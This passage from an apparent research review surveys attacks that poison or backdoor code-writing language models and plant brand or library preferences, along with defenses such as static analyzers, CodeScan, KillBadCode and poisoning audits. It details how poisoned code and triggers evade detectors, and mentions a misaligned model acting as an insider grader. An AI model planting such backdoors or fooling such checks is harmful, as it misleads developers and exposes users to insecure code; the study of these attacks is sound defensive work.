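Before language models wrote whole programs, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that an attacker could increase such mistakes in tools that suggest a programmer's next few words of code. One of their targets was the choice of encryption mode. An old mode called ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the original remain visible. Data encrypted with ECB still decrypts correctly, so a functional test would pass.

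The attacker could add crafted files to public repositories used for training or fine-tune the model on those files directly. With direct fine-tuning, the probability that a tool based on GPT-2 suggested the insecure encryption mode ECB first rose from 0 to 100%. A targeted version of the attack raised it from 0 to 73% in one chosen repository and left it near zero elsewhere. Later attacks, including TrojanPuzzle, focused on making the poisoned examples or the resulting code harder to detect.

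Most backdoors need the attacker to get a trigger into the victim's prompt. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this by using the formatting of the programmer's existing code as the trigger. The attacker poisons an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. Many teams run automatic formatters that standardize spacing and line breaks, so anyone who uses the model and the formatter the attacker chose sets off the backdoor without knowing it.

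The researchers mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned in two rounds. The first round taught the model to tell five formatting styles apart, using about 100,000 real scripts. The second used between 13,600 and 32,700 examples for each weakness, half with both the trigger and vulnerable code and half with neither. They then took real scripts that dealt with relevant operations, removed a function from each, and had the model fill it in. The table gives the percentage of completed scripts in which CodeQL, a static analyzer, found the intended weakness.

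| Weakness | Poisoned model, trigger present | Poisoned model, no trigger | Original model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| System command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Scripts injected into web pages | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The attack's success depended on the surrounding code. With the trigger present, on 1,000 randomly chosen scripts, the model poisoned for unchecked input wrote code with that weakness 46.8% of the time, and the model poisoned for SQL injection wrote code open to SQL injection 1.0% of the time. The method also worked on three other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 secure scripts hardly helped. Its rate for unchecked input went from 97.6 to 97.8%,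 and its rate for SQL injection fell from 72.4 to 60.2%.

The poisoned models solved fewer programming problems than the original model, a loss that a developer who had the original for comparison could notice. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the original solved 85.4% and the five poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, the score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%.

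Tran and colleagues did not run functional tests on the vulnerable scripts, so their results don't show how many worked. They used CodeQL both to select the training examples and to measure success, so the model may have learned to write the patterns CodeQL recognizes.

### Misleading bug reports

In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that deliberately vulnerable code can pass real tests, though they did not train or poison any model. Their attacker writes a bug report for an agent that repairs software automatically. The report describes a real bug but adds misleading debugging details, which lead the agent to include vulnerable code along with the repair. The vulnerable code runs only on a particular input, so the project's tests never reach it.

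The researchers tried the attack on 300 bug-fixing tasks, using 12 combinations of agents and models. Among the patches that fixed the bug and passed the tests, 71 to 91% contained the planted weakness, compared with at most 20% for three other attacks. The 91% came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs, so that figure is based on about 33 patches. The evidence from Claude Sonnet 4 is firmer because it fixed more bugs. With one agent, it fixed 45% of them, nearly as many as without the attack, and 87% of those patches contained the weakness.

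Those percentages come from a static analyzer and a check that other code called the vulnerable function. Using inputs they wrote by hand, the researchers exploited 10 to 73% of the correct patches. They consider this a minimum because they could not try every input. As a defense, they asked another language model to separate the attacks from ordinary cases. It was right 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

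These agents behaved normally again as soon as the bug report was no longer misleading, because the attack changed their input and not their weights. But the vendor of a training environment also writes bug reports, and an agent that follows a misleading one during training produces a rollout with vulnerable code that passes its tests. GRPO would then reinforce this behavior only if such rollouts scored higher than secure ones.

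### How ordinary mistakes hide the poison

A reviewer who finds SQL injection in a model's program can't tell from the program whether poisoning caused it, because unpoisoned models and people make the same mistake. Library B, by contrast, was rare, so a sudden increase in its use would look odd.

Counting weaknesses across many programs works better, but the high baseline makes small changes hard to detect. Suppose a clean model writes SQL injection in 10% of relevant programs and poison raises this to 15%. A standard statistical test would need about 700 programs from each model to detect the rise four times out of five. The developer would then have to rule out innocent causes. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that some of the newest models again wrote weaknesses that their predecessors had avoided, and none of these models is known to have been poisoned. If the poison has a trigger,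 the overall rate may hardly change.

Ordinary faults in training material also make sabotage harder to notice. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 873 attempts from a set used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the true fix in a case that the bug report described. These were functional errors, not necessarily security weaknesses, but a developer who finds bad examples in a purchased environment has little reason to suspect sabotage.

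Task descriptions can accidentally favor insecure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues had a model draft their descriptions from vulnerable programs. They then had five security experts and the same model, now shown the real fix, check the drafts for wording that would require the vulnerable design. A vendor that skipped this check might unintentionally penalize secure solutions, and a dishonest vendor could do so deliberately and claim it was an accident.

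Asking for secure code may help distinguish a poisoned model from one that writes insecure code for other reasons. When Wu, Ge and colleagues added a one-sentence security reminder to every task, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models improved by 16 to 17 points. Security instructions made almost no difference to the poisoned model of Tran and colleagues. On a set of synthetic scripts with the trigger present, its rate of unchecked input was 94.9% with or without the instructions. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which nobody had deliberately poisoned, improved by only 1.1 points after the reminder. The test would also miss a backdoor unless the developer happened to include the trigger.

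### Evidence from reinforcement learning

None of these attacks used reinforcement learning to plant insecure code. Schuster et al. and Tran et al. trained their models to imitate examples that the attacker had written. This makes a weakness easier to plant, because the model learns from the examples even if it would never have written them, and nobody has to run them. Schuster et al. even allowed their poisoned files to be broken. In RLVR, the policy has to write the insecure program itself, and the program has to pass its tests.

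In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made coding agents issue a harmful command when they encountered a trigger. This damaged the agents' coding ability, which the researchers repaired with a short period of reinforcement learning. The backdoor survived, with attack success rates of up to 96.2%. Boisvert and colleagues also found that GRPO on clean tasks left a backdoor in place, but in both cases supervised training had planted it. Guo and colleagues did plant a backdoor through RLVR, but it made the model answer harmful requests and did not affect the security of its code.

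The closest experiment on code is in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which describes agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions, with versions selected by benchmark score. The researchers poisoned the benchmark with code that leaked data. When solutions could pass with or without the leak, the agents did not adopt it. When the hidden tests required the leak, the best-scoring agent included it in 12 of 30 solutions to new tasks. This difference fits how GRPO works, but the experiment selected among versions of an agent without updating the model's weights, and 30 solutions are a small sample. A developer's own tests would also expose the requirement.

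GRPO might spread insecure code more easily than it spreads the use of library B. If a policy uses B in 1% of its programs, only about 8% of groups of eight include a program that uses it. If 72% of a policy's working programs are insecure, as on GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark tasks, and each program is an independent draw, about 93% of groups of eight working programs contain both secure and insecure versions. A bonus for insecure code would therefore almost always reward some programs in a group more than others. The KL penalty would also be a weaker obstacle, because going from 72% to 100% adds only 0.33 nats of divergence, compared with 4.6 for going from 1% to 100%.

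The 93% is probably too high, since the 72% is an average across tasks and a model may write the same version of a given program every time. A vendor could change the mix of secure and insecure rollouts by putting insecure code in the repository. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that every agent tested on C and C++ repositories wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. No attacker was involved and the agents were not in training, but the same effect could produce insecure rollouts for a poisoned reward to reinforce.

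Reinforcement learning can change how secure a model's code is when the reward measures security. Wu, Ge and colleagues cite several projects that trained models to write safer code by adding a security reward. A vendor could include the same measurement in its score with the opposite sign to reward less secure code, and every functional test would still pass.

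## Security analyzers as extra graders

A developer who wants secure code can add a static analyzer to the graders. The analyzer does not run the program, so nobody has to write hostile inputs. In the order-lookup example, it can accept the parameterized SQL query and reject the one built by joining strings, which shrinks the acceptance set.

### How an analyzer finds a fault

The simplest analyzers match patterns in the structure of code. Bandit, a tool for Python, converts a program into a syntax tree and runs a series of checks on it. The tree records the program's structure, including function calls and their arguments. Semgrep compares code with written rules, each linked to a class of weakness. For example, a rule might flag any database call whose query is built by joining strings.

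More advanced tools, such as CodeQL, also follow data through the program. They work from lists of sources, where outside data enters, and sinks, where it could do harm. They mark data from a source as tainted, trace it through variables and functions, and raise an alert if it reaches a sink without first being made safe. In the lookup, the typed name is the source and the database call is the sink. CodeQL can connect them even when they are in different functions.

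Both methods work only if someone has described the danger in advance. Suppose the lookup lets any logged-in customer see everyone's orders. The query is ordinary, and its syntax doesn't indicate who should be allowed to run it. This is why analyzers miss most faults in a program's logic, authentication and configuration.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how much Semgrep and Bandit miss. They had models write programs for three Python benchmarks and compared the tools' alerts with a separate check: security tests for SecEvalPlus, live attacks for BaxBench, and a language model judge for RiskyPy. The table covers only the working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

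| Benchmark | Working programs that are insecure | Insecure programs that the tools flag | Flagged programs that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |

The analyzers did well on RiskyPy partly because its designers kept only tasks on which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution. Even there, about half of the flagged programs were safe. On BaxBench, a flagged program was no more likely to be insecure than any other working program. An analyzer used as a grader would therefore penalize many safe programs and pass many unsafe ones.

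### Putting the findings into a reward

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a small coding model with the reward

R = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score.

The security score is 1 if Bandit finds nothing and falls as findings accumulate. The functional score gives partial credit. It is 0.2 if the code is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 is given in proportion to the tests passed. Without partial credit, a weak model that fails every test would get no signal about which failures came closer.

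Adding the two scores lets one compensate for the other. A program that passes every test but gets the worst security score earns 0.6, while one that prints a wrong answer but has a clean security report earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. When a task is hard to solve without triggering an alert, the policy could therefore raise its reward by submitting a wrong program that triggers none.

Sijwali and Saha's pilot evaluation does not show whether the security score made code safer. They tested four versions of the model on 20 prompts each, and Bandit found no issues in any output, so every program had a security score of 1. But only 15 to 60% of the outputs were valid Python. Analyzers report nothing on code they cannot parse, so some of the perfect scores probably came from invalid programs. The best version passed at least one test on only one prompt.

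### Guiding a model while it writes

An analyzer can also influence a model's code without training the model. In a method they call Steering, Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after each line the model wrote. When Semgrep raised an alert, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue.

On RiskyPy, Steering raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of programs that were both functional and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share judged secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Steering used 1.7 times as many output tokens as unguided generation. Repeatedly rewriting the finished program based on Bandit's reports raised the functional and secure share to 66.2%, but used 9.8 times as many tokens as unguided generation. Asking the model to criticize and revise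 its own work achieved most of the improvement without an analyzer, reaching 63.5%, but used 18.3 times as many tokens.

Steering helped only under certain conditions:

- The analyzer has to be able to detect the weakness. On SecEvalPlus it rarely raised an alert, and no method improved significantly on unguided generation.
- The alert must not conflict with the task. BaxBench requires servers to accept outside connections, which one Semgrep rule flags. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. DeepSeek's share of functional and secure programs fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.
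- The model has to be capable of making the repair. Two older Qwen2.5 models often broke the program when a fix required restructuring it, and the one with 72 billion parameters did little better than the one with 14 billion.

The RiskyPy security results also depend on the language model judge. Its judgments matched one human expert's on 74% of a sample of programs and the other's on 72%, while the experts agreed with each other on only 66%.

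### Attackers who design code around the detectors

Schuster and colleagues' poisoned training files contained openly insecure code, so a developer could find and discard them with a static analyzer. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) designed two attacks, Covert and TrojanPuzzle, whose poisoned files pass static analysis. TrojanPuzzle also leaves out the most suspicious part of the insecure code, so searching for known bad text fails too.

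With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, a model with 350 million parameters wrote insecure code at least once in ten attempts on 41.9% of relevant prompts when the poisoned files were openly insecure. The rate was 41.3% after the Covert attack and 20.4% after TrojanPuzzle. Covert, which hides the insecure code from analyzers, therefore worked almost as well as the open attack, while TrojanPuzzle, which also hides it from text searches, worked about half as often.

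These attacks keep analyzers from flagging the training files, but an analyzer can still flag the code that the poisoned model later writes. In RLVR, the graders score the policy's own code, so this kind of concealment would not help an attacker.

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack that removed that protection by disguising the weakness itself, so that both the training files and the model's output pass. The disguised code evaded five analyzers and GPT-4 acting as a reviewer. In one test, the poisoned model wrote disguised code in 123 to 178 of 400 attempts, depending on how long training lasted, compared with 154 to 162 for undisguised code. The attacker needed to know only which tools were common, not which ones the developer used, and this middle level of knowledge was enough to make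 a clean report unreliable.

Newer language models recognize most of those disguises. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 insecure samples disguised to evade GPT-4. When told which weakness to look for, GPT-4 recognized 22.7% of them, GPT-5 mini 98%, and GPT-5.4 all of them. The samples included no safe code, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

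The researchers then used GPT-5 to disguise a weakness so that GPT-5 itself would miss it. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out what the resulting code did but did not report it as a vulnerability, while two smaller models reported the wrong weakness. This was a single example, but it suggests that a stronger reviewer helps mainly until attackers can practice against it.

### Scanning the finished model

The same paper introduces CodeScan, which checks a finished model for poisoning. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of the attacker's code, it tends to complete the rest, even without the trigger. CodeScan uses this by taking 20 ordinary prompts on which a clean model would write secure code and adding one candidate token to the end of each. It compares the syntax trees of the model's continuations, ignoring differences in names and values. If many continuations share a structure, GPT-5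 mini checks that structure for the weakness in question. CodeScan repeats this with the next candidate token until it finds a match or runs out of time.

Yan, Arora and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, mostly with 7 billion parameters. They re-implemented Covert, TrojanPuzzle, CodeBreaker and an attack by Schuster and colleagues on newer coding models, with three weaknesses as targets. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned 7B models and recovered the right insecure code from 81. It wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models. It also detected the poison in all six larger models. A scan took just under an hour on average.

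The researchers tested CodeScan against attackers who adapt to it, though on only a few models. An attacker could use less poison to try to avoid detection, but no amount they tried produced a working backdoor that CodeScan missed. CodeScan recovered the insecure code even when the attack rarely worked. An attacker could also teach a model several versions of the same weakness. With three versions, CodeScan found two and missed the third, but the model produced the missed version for only 2 of 20 prompts, even with five attempts at each.

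The code disguised with GPT-5 was a harder case. CodeScan reproduced it when the researchers supplied the correct first token, but no available reviewer could reliably recognize the weakness, so the researchers had to do that themselves. A fully automatic scan would probably have missed it.

CodeScan also needs the developer to name the weakness in advance, and common mistakes can make its results less reliable. For one of the three weaknesses, clean models often wrote a widely used insecure pattern, so the researchers told the reviewer to ignore it. A poison that only made such a pattern more frequent could go undetected because of this exception. All the poisoned models had learned from examples with nearly identical insecure code. But RLVR reinforces programs the policy wrote itself, which may vary more and leave less shared structure for the scanner to find.

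### Looking for unnatural code

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, instead look for triggers in training data before a model trains on it. Their detector, KillBadCode, relies on the fact that programmers write repetitive code, so an inserted trigger tends to look out of place. It trains a simple language model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 clean samples. It then deletes each token of the suspect data one at a time and measures how much more predictable the code becomes. It adds up these changes for each token across the whole dataset to distinguish a repeated trigger from a name that is merely unusual in one file. Finally, it removes every sample that contains one of the ten most suspicious tokens.

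Across 20 combinations of attack and task, KillBadCode found every poisoned sample. It wrongly removed 8.3% of clean samples on average and 23% in the worst case. Sun and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew the method and chose more natural triggers, and it still found 96.5% and 94.9% of the poisoned samples. A very common word made a natural-looking trigger, but the attack worked poorly because the word also appeared in so many clean samples.

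KillBadCode could screen the code files in a purchased environment, although it does not cover triggers in comments. It is less suited to grading rollouts, because the policy writes them in its own usual style and an SQL query built by joining strings contains no odd token. If the poison has no trigger, the code may contain nothing unnatural for it to detect.

### What a clean report rewards

When a developer adds an analyzer to the reward, the policy gains from anything that prevents an alert. It earns the same reward for safe code as for insecure code written in a form that the analyzer does not recognize.

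Suppose that 70% of a policy's working programs are insecure and flagged, 20% are safe, and 10% are insecure but not flagged. If training eliminates the flagged programs and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, 67% of programs will be safe and 33% will have undetected weaknesses. Insecure programs fall from 80% to 33%, but undetected weaknesses become more than three times as common, and the analyzer no longer flags anything. The ratio could also get worse if the undetected insecure version is easier to get working, because it would pass its tests more often. A small bonus from a vendor for that version would have the same effect.

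Lunghi and colleagues found a gap of this kind without training any model. They compared four ways of using analyzer alerts with three models, again on RiskyPy. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that the judge considered working and secure rose significantly in only two. After Steering, 8.6 to 12.1% of the alerts had disappeared from working programs that were still insecure. Some of those programs may have contained a second, unrelated weakness, so the figure is an upper limit on how often a fault remained but no longer triggered an alert.

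In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one group of models to hide weaknesses in working patches and another group to find them. A patch with a hidden weakness earned a reward only if it passed its tests and a real attack succeeded against the running program. They used a static check to label weaknesses for their reports but kept it out of the reward, so that neither group could learn to tailor its behavior to an analyzer.

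Their smaller reviewer, with 7 billion parameters, reached 64.8% balanced accuracy on four unfamiliar applications, compared with 60.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% for guessing. The trained reviewer still made many mistakes. Running attacks gives firmer evidence than a clean report, but somebody has to prepare an attack for each class of weakness.

### Using several analyzers

A second analyzer helps most when it works differently from the first. Yan, Wang and colleagues tested this in experiments on CodeBreaker. The attacker revised insecure code to get past Semgrep, Bandit and a third tool, and the researchers then checked the results with CodeQL and SonarCloud, which the attacker had not used. CodeQL caught 38% of the revised programs for one weakness, 21% for another and none for the third. SonarCloud never caught more than 6%. In two of the three cases, even crude revisions always passed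 SonarCloud, so it may have had no effective rule for those weaknesses.

Semgrep and Bandit overlap more. Lunghi and colleagues note that the two tools share rules for the most common dangerous patterns in their benchmarks, and the tools' alert rates rose and fell together on RiskyPy. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them as guides for a diffusion model, another type of code generator. With either tool, the share of secure programs rose from 54.7% to 62.7%, and the share that were both functional and secure rose from 14.7% to 17.3%. CodeQL timed out. A purpose-built analyzer that reused rules from all three tools but could handle unfinished programs raised the share that were both functional and secure to 24.7%, so adapting the rules helped more than switching tools in that setting.

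Combining analyzers also combines their false alarms. If a reward requires a clean report from every tool, one mistaken rule is enough to penalize a safe program. Because the tools all work from known dangers, even together they can't determine from an ordinary query which customers may see which orders, and they wouldn't flag library B while its current version is harmless.

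## Steering models toward products, libraries and sources

Any harm from steering a model toward a particular library comes from how often the model chooses that library across thousands of programs, which a grader that judges one program at a time can't measure. The same is true of a brand name or a link to a particular website that keeps turning up in a model's answers.

### Preferences that nobody planted

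Models strongly favor some providers even without an attacker. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, all now at least two years old, coding tasks that called for an outside service, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting, but left the choice of provider open. The researchers measured how unevenly the models chose using the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider gets an equal share and approaches 1 when a single provider gets everything. The median was 0.80, the value that would result if one of ten providers got 90% of the uses and the other nine split the rest evenly. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's programs used Google's service.

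Market share did not fully explain these preferences. Amazon held 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, but the models used Amazon in more than 30% of their cloud hosting programs and Microsoft in only 2%. When the prompt included working or broken code to modify, the models also switched the service provider it used without being asked in 2% of cases. In a user study, 87% of participants did not notice such a switch and accepted the code.

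*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found that models choose libraries just as narrowly. The researchers gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library, but didn't specify which one. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, a numerical library, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. For new projects that needed high performance, the models chose Python 58% of the time, although faster languages would have been more suitable, and they never chose Rust.

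Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best libraries and languages for each project. The rankings only weakly matched what the models then used in their code. A developer who suspects a poisoned preference therefore can't rely on the model's recommendations and has to count the libraries used in the code it writes.

Some preferences favor the company behind the model. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 20 scenarios where several cloud companies offer comparable services. Ten of the models came from companies that sell such services or are closely tied to one that does, and the other three, which had no such connection, served as controls. They measured how much more often each of the ten chose its own company's services than the controls did. This comparison removes any preference that all the models share, such as one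 for the best-documented service.

When the models answered single prompts, six of the ten favored their own company by a statistically significant margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, 18.8 percentage points, which grew to 39.2 points when the models worked as agents and built ten-file repositories. Early choices also tended to carry over. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's share averaged 90.3% across four later files that did unrelated jobs. Catal and colleagues caution that they measured behavior and found no evidence of intent.

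### Why a planted preference is hard to recognize

Developers can fairly easily detect a change in a model's preferences if they look for one. If poisoning raised the share of programs that use a particular cloud provider from 30% to 40%, comparing about 360 programs from each model would usually reveal the increase. But as with insecure code, the increase could have an innocent cause, such as new documentation in the training data or a legitimate environment built around one company's tools.

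The developer also has no correct distribution to compare the model's choices with. Market shares are a poor guide, as the figures for Microsoft show, and nobody would want a model to use every provider equally. An earlier version of the model is a better baseline, but all training is meant to change the model and will also change some of its preferences.

Steering is easiest to hide when it favors a well-known product. An attacker who sells a popular service could gain ten points and stay within the differences that Catal and colleagues found between ordinary models. If library B's import rate rose from 1% to 50%, the change would look strange to anyone who monitored import rates during training. The attacker could make the rise less visible by confining it to one kind of task.

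### Planting content through training examples

The first experiments on planting such preferences used supervised training. In 2023, Shu, Wang and colleagues introduced AutoPoison in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. The attacker asks a language model to answer ordinary questions and mention a chosen name, then pairs each answer with the original question, so the training example doesn't include the request to mention the name. The answers are fluent and mostly do what the question asks, so a reviewer who reads one has little reason to reject it.

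The researchers poisoned between 1 and 10% of the training examples for models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. As the share of poisoned examples grew, the models mentioned the target brand, McDonald's, more often in answers to new questions, and larger models were more susceptible. The method also worked with an invented brand and with an exact web address. One poisoned model gave the same YouTube link to someone asking about a Wisconsin ballot and to someone planning a first date in San Francisco.

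Benchmark scores hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the attack is hard to notice. The unpoisoned model scored 25.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. That is about what guessing would score, so poisoning had little room to lower it.

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence with 12 newer models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. The attacker wants the model to insert a name, place, animal or year into its output on one task, such as writing a poem from a title, and to behave normally on all others. The task itself is the trigger, so the user doesn't have to type anything unusual.

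Ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones were often enough to make a model insert the attacker's content. In its most vulnerable setting, each of 11 models inserted the content in more than 70% of its poems. Averaged over all settings, the rate was 38.8% for poems and 22.0% and 12.3% for two kinds of story. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in about 0.5% of outputs. The poisoned models' scores on three standard benchmarks differed from the original models' by one percentage point on average and by at most 3.4.

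Some models learned a general rule from the poisoned examples. In one set of experiments, the ten examples contained seven different years. The trained models used an average of 39 different years, and 82% of the years they wrote had not appeared in the poisoned examples. But when the models used people's names, they mostly repeated two or three they had seen. If a model can learn a preference for a whole category, an attacker might be able to promote a family of related products, and a developer who counted mentions of only one product would underestimate the change.

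Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead, the average success rate fell from 43.1% to 4.7%.

### Auditing a finished model for planted content

Three members of the PoisonForge team, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), then built an audit for this kind of attack in *Localize-and-Detect*. They assume that the auditor can query the model before and after fine-tuning, can't see the training data, and has a list of 141 tasks that an attacker might have targeted.

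The audit gives the earlier and finished models the same text for each task and measures how much their next-token predictions differ. For each of the three tasks with the largest differences, it collects 90 responses from each model and looks for words or phrases that recur in the finished model's responses but never appear in the earlier model's. If any such word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the finished model's responses, the audit reports poisoning.

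The researchers tested it on 108 poisoned models based on Llama and 108 based on Qwen. It identified the right task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. Among the 53 Llama models that inserted the attacker's content at least 60% of the time, it identified the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, but this depended on narrowing the list to three tasks. A search through all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30.

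The same paper shows that training all the weights does not reliably prevent the attack. Of 72 poisoned models trained this way, 16 inserted the content at least 60% of the time. All 16 were trained at the higher of the learning rates tested. The audit named the right task for 15 of the 16.

An attacker who knows the audit can evade it in several ways. When the researchers removed the targeted task from the audit's list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Of 12 attacks that varied the wording, only two still worked well, and the audit caught both. But another attack rotated its target among five aliases and stayed above 60% overall, while no single alias was common enough to raise an alarm. The audit also missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems, because the original model sometimes used that word too.

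Library B would probably escape the audit for the same reason as "Birds". The original model uses B in 1% of its programs, so a sample of 90 has about a 60% chance of including at least one that uses B. The audit would then disregard B, however often the finished model used it. Even if none of the 90 programs used B, a finished model that used it half the time would stay below the 60% threshold. For libraries, comparing rates would work better than looking for content that the original model never produced, but it would raise more false alarms, since honest training shifts these rates too.

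### Rewarding brevity and praise together

All these attacks trained a model to imitate examples that the attacker had prepared. The experiment closest to a vendor's hidden bonus comes from LASR Labs, a London research program on risks from advanced AI. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) consider an insider at an AI company, either an employee or a misaligned model that grades another model's responses. The company wants to train a model to give shorter answers, and the insider wants the same training to make the model fond of something.

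The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each prompt. Three graders scored every response:

- A program rewarded brevity by counting the response's length.
- A language model rewarded praise of a chosen entity, on a scale from −1 for hostility to +1 for enthusiasm, with 0 for responses that did not mention it.
- Another language model scored whether the response was coherent and addressed the prompt.

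The entity was either the United Kingdom or turkeys, the birds. The researchers built the training set by taking 500 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and replacing some with prompts that invited the model to discuss the entity, such as a request to name the best British shortbread. Without these prompts, few responses would mention the entity, and the praise grader would score nearly all of them the same.

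The researchers asked the trained model 50 questions that required it to choose between the entity and an alternative. The original model chose the entity about 20% of the time. When a quarter of the training prompts were poisoned, this rose to more than 40% for both entities within 120 training steps. The model's answers also became much shorter, as the company wanted. After the same amount of training, the model named turkeys more often when asked for its favorite animal, but it did not name the United Kingdom more often when asked for its favorite country.

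The experiment shows that one reinforcement learning run can meet the developer's goal and plant a preference at the same time. The brevity score probably helped the attack. Every response below a certain length earned the full score, so once the model had learned to write short answers, they all received the same brevity score. Praise and coherence then determined the advantages, much as a bonus for B does when every program passes its tests. The KL penalty, with a β of 0.03, was too weak to prevent the change. At that strength, the formula for the optimal policy implies that a bonus of about 0.14 can raise a behavior from 1% to half of all outputs, and the praise grader could award a full point.

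The size of that reward also limits what we can conclude from the result about hidden bonuses. The praise score had the same range as the brevity score, and anyone who read the praise grader's instructions would have found the poison immediately. A developer who replaced the insider's graders would have removed it. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether a much smaller reward would work, or whether additional graders would expose it. Their defenses examined only the training data.

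### Filters that looked for poisoned prompts

The researchers tried three filters that removed suspicious prompts before training. The first used GPT-5-mini to identify odd themes in the dataset and check each prompt against them. A word-frequency filter removed prompts containing words that were much more common than in a clean reference set. A semantic filter used numerical representations of meaning to find prompts that were more similar to one another than to the clean set. For comparison, the researchers also deleted a tenth of the prompts at random.

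The table gives the share of poisoned prompts that each method removed, followed by the share of clean prompts it removed by mistake. The last column shows results for an attacker who used existing Alpaca prompts about British subjects instead of writing new ones.

| Method | Turkeys, 25% poisoned | UK, 25% poisoned | UK, existing prompts, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
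| GPT-5-mini | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Semantic | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

The filters worked much better against turkeys, probably because turkeys appear in only 0.1% of ordinary Alpaca samples, compared with 2.2% for the United Kingdom. A cluster of prompts about an unusual subject is easy to find, which favors an attacker who promotes something common, as the uneven baseline also does.

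Filtering weakened the turkey attack more than random deletion did. When the target was the United Kingdom, filtering and random deletion lowered the model's preference by about the same amount. Random deletion leaves the proportion of poisoned prompts almost unchanged, so it should not have weakened the attack, and these drops may have been ordinary variation between training runs. In the attack with newly written UK prompts, the model's preference at the final step was lowest, at 14%, after filtering by GPT-5-mini, which had removed only 7% of the poisoned prompts.

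False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than the table suggests. The researchers set the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean prompts, then applied it to an unpoisoned collection of harmful requests of the kind developers use in safety training. It flagged 77.6% of them. Developers buy environments for material that existing datasets lack, so a filter that looks for unusual data could reject much of what they paid for.

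In the supervised version of the attack, the researchers instructed the original Gemma-3-12B to love the entity and had it write short answers. They removed every answer that openly referred to the entity and trained the same model on the rest. This version required poisoning 75% of the examples, compared with 25% for reinforcement learning, but it was harder to filter, and no filter found more than 16% of the poisoned examples. The same group extended this approach in a later attack called Phantom Transfer.

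A developer would have noticed that something had gone wrong in these experiments, because scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, fell by 10 to 15 percentage points in every attack. This drop is far larger than in PoisonForge and would make many developers discard the model. But the developer might attribute it to training the model to be brief, since very short answers leave less room to reason. The study covered only one base model, two entities and one legitimate training goal, and the results differed considerably between the two entities.

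### When a preference becomes a security problem

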